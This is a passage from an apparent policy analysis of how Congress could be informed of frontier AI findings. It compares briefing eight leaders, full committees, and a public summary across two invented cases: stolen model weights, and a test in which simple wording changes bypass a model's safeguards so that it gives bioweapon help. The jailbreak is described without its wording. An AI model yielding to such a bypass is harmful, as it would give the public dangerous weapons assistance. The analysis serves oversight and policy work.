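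Telling only eight people reduces the number who could misuse the information, but keeping it secret for longer gives them more time to do so. Eight people who hold a secret for 180 days have 1,440 person-days in which to trade on it, while forty people who learn the same secret 30 days before a public summary have 1,200. This measure is crude, because people differ in honesty and most price-sensitive secrets lose value with time, but a small audience is not enough protection by itself.

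The President must keep a record of who received each covert action notice and when. A law on AI findings could require a similar record, with a copy for each chamber's ethics committee, which could compare the dates with members' trades. The law could also bar everyone named in the record from trading in AI companies until the finding became public, much as companies stop their own executives from trading before they announce results.

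### Published proposals

Members of Congress have published several plans for testing frontier models, but the parts that deal with results mostly concern companies and regulators. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would make large developers hire licensed auditors. The auditors would have access to company materials and report to CAISI, according to a bill summary quoted by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Senate bill S. 2938 would set up classified testing and give each participating company a formal report on the risks found. Draft legislation from the House Science Committee (2026) would let developers agree to classified and unclassified evaluations.

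These bills would create findings that Congress could ask for. Any of them could easily include a clause giving committees the same reports that the regulator or the company gets, after a short delay and with trade secrets removed where possible.

Two requests from senators come closer to a plan for access. In their August letter, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) called for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in statute. They were asking about policy, and they requested an unclassified reply with a classified annex. That format would also suit a test result, since officials would have to justify each item they moved to the annex. The June letter released by the Office of Senator Budd went further in one respect, with a request that CAISI's research itself be public where possible.

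Amodei's proposed law would require companies to disclose serious incidents, according to Parekh. Public disclosure by developers would reduce the need for secret briefings, though it would not cover what the government learned through intelligence or its own classified tests.

### Stolen model weights

Two invented findings show how the choice of audience works. Each goes through three possible systems, none taken from a bill.

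- **Eight leaders:** The President tells the Gang of Eight within two days and gives the other intelligence committee members a general description. The 180-day rule applies.
- **Full committees:** One committee responsible for AI in each chamber hears within two days. All of its members attend, with cleared technical staff. Nothing has to become public.
- **Committees with a public summary:** The same people hear within two days, and the agency must publish an unclassified summary by day 30. The committees can vote to postpone it, but not beyond day 180, if publication would help an attacker or damage an investigation.

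In one case, the National Security Agency confirms on day 0 that a foreign intelligence service has copied a developer's model weights. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The agency learned of the theft from intercepted messages, and the FBI suspects that an employee helped.

| System | Day 2 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
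|---|---|---|---|
| Eight leaders | Eight leaders know about the theft; other intelligence committee members know its general subject | No change | No change; by day 182 the President must inform the intelligence committees or renew the limit |
| Full committees | All members of both AI committees and their cleared experts know | The same people know, and have questioned the agency and the developer | The same people know |
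| Committees with a public summary | All members of both AI committees and their cleared experts know | The committees have postponed the summary to protect the investigation | The public knows that a theft took place and what kind of security failed; the intercepts and the suspect's name stay secret |

The eight-leader rule works reasonably well here for the first month. A leak could warn the suspected employee and deprive the agency of its source, and the executive branch is responsible for the urgent work, which is catching the thief and warning other developers. Legislators outside the group lose little by waiting a few weeks.

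But extending the rule to this case could leave Congress worse informed than it is now. Intercepting messages is an intelligence activity, so the agency would ordinarily report the theft to both full intelligence committees. An amendment that covered all AI findings would give the President clear legal authority to stop the agency from doing so.

By day 180 there is also less to protect. The foreign service has known all along that it has the weights, so secrecy mainly hides how the United States found out. Meanwhile, Congress may be deciding whether to set minimum security standards for developers, and most members would not know that a thief had already gotten past existing security measures.

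The full-committee system gives the specialists time to work out what went wrong and draft a bill, but they would have to defend the bill in public without their best evidence. Only the public summary would let them cite that evidence.

### Safeguards that fail in tests

In the other case, government testers confirm on day 0 that a few simple wording changes defeat the safeguards on a popular model, which then gives detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer starts working on a fix.

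| System | Day 2 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight leaders | Eight leaders know about the failure; other intelligence committee members know its general subject | No change, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem | No change; by day 182 the President must inform the intelligence committees or renew the limit |
| Full committees | All members of both AI committees and their cleared experts know | They also know whether the fix worked when the testers tried again | The same people know, and can discuss the failure only in private |
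| Committees with a public summary | All members of both AI committees and their cleared experts know | The public learns which model failed, how serious the failure was and whether the fix worked, but not the wording | Legislators can already have held public hearings and proposed a law |

The eight-leader rule suits this case poorly because no foreign government's reaction is at stake and there is no source to protect. The wording that defeats the safeguards is dangerous, but neither eight legislators nor forty need it, so the briefers could leave it out. Congress needs to know how easily the safeguards failed, whether the developer knew, and whether other companies' models have the same weakness. A committee with experts would be much better than the eight leaders at asking about these things.

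The 30-day deadline could be too short if repairs were slow. At the June hearing Jack Cable, chief executive of the software security company Corridor, testified that owners had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 software flaws Anthropic had found with its Mythos model and disclosed. Changing the safeguards on a model that one company runs should be quicker than getting thousands of organisations to update their software. But if the developer had released the weights publicly, it could not repair the copies people had already downloaded. The committees would therefore need their power to postpone a summary, and perhaps they should have to vote every 30 days to extend the postponement.

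An agency could also meet the deadline with a summary too vague to be useful. Committee experts who had read the full finding could spot that and demand a better one, but eight leaders without staff would have more trouble noticing.

### The case for telling eight leaders

The best argument for the eight-leader rule is that companies and agencies often have a choice about what to share, and may share more, and sooner, with a smaller audience. Forlini reported that government review of frontier models is voluntary. A developer that expects several dozen legislators and aides to read about its worst failures may decline to submit its next model, and then neither the government nor Congress learns anything. An agency with an important source may delay a report to a large committee for weeks while its lawyers argue over the text. Eight leaders could hear about a problem within two days, before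 anyone was sure how serious it was, and could ask for wider briefings later.

The group also always includes four members of each party, so a President cannot use it to brief only political allies. Its members already have secure ways to receive classified information, and the preparations for the bin Laden raid suggest that at least some of them can keep a very valuable secret for months.

The evidence that companies would refuse a larger audience is mixed. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which a committee aide described to Axios as "proactive engagement". But the companies had impressive new models to talk about, and might have been less forthcoming about a failure. The argument for a small group is therefore most convincing for bad news that a company could otherwise keep to itself. It would be much weaker if Congress required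 testing and reporting.

Agencies do not reliably share information sooner when the group receiving it is small. According to Senator Warner, the eight leaders had to negotiate for six months before they could read the whistleblower complaint about Tulsi Gabbard in February 2026. A short legal deadline would probably speed up disclosure more than limiting the number of recipients would.

### The case against

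The main argument against the rule is that a frontier model may endanger the public, which Congress protects mostly by passing laws, and eight members can't pass a law on their own. A restricted briefing might even make a law less likely, because the administration could tell critics that it had informed Congress, while the leaders it had briefed could not explain what was missing from the debate. Something close to this happened in October 2001, when the Senate voted on surveillance powers on the same day that officials told two of its members about a secret programme those powers did not cover.

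The rule would also let a President decide when most legislators learned that his own AI policy had failed. The President already has much of this power, since no general law requires him to tell Congress about frontier model tests, and notifying eight members would be better than notifying none. But Congress would be writing a new rule, so it could choose a better one, and once it had accepted restricted notice as normal, it might struggle to get wider notice later.

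Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. The hotline may soon give Chinese officials a more regular channel for learning about AI incidents than most members of Congress have. Depending on what it covers, Chinese officials could hear about an AI accident before the Senate Commerce Committee does.

A much shorter restriction would meet many of these objections. The President could tell the eight leaders within two days, and after 30 days the finding would pass automatically to committees with cleared experts, unless those committees agreed to wait. Only a few legislators would still know of the finding at first, while companies and agencies checked it and began repairs. The important change from section 3093 would be that the President could no longer renew the restriction alone.
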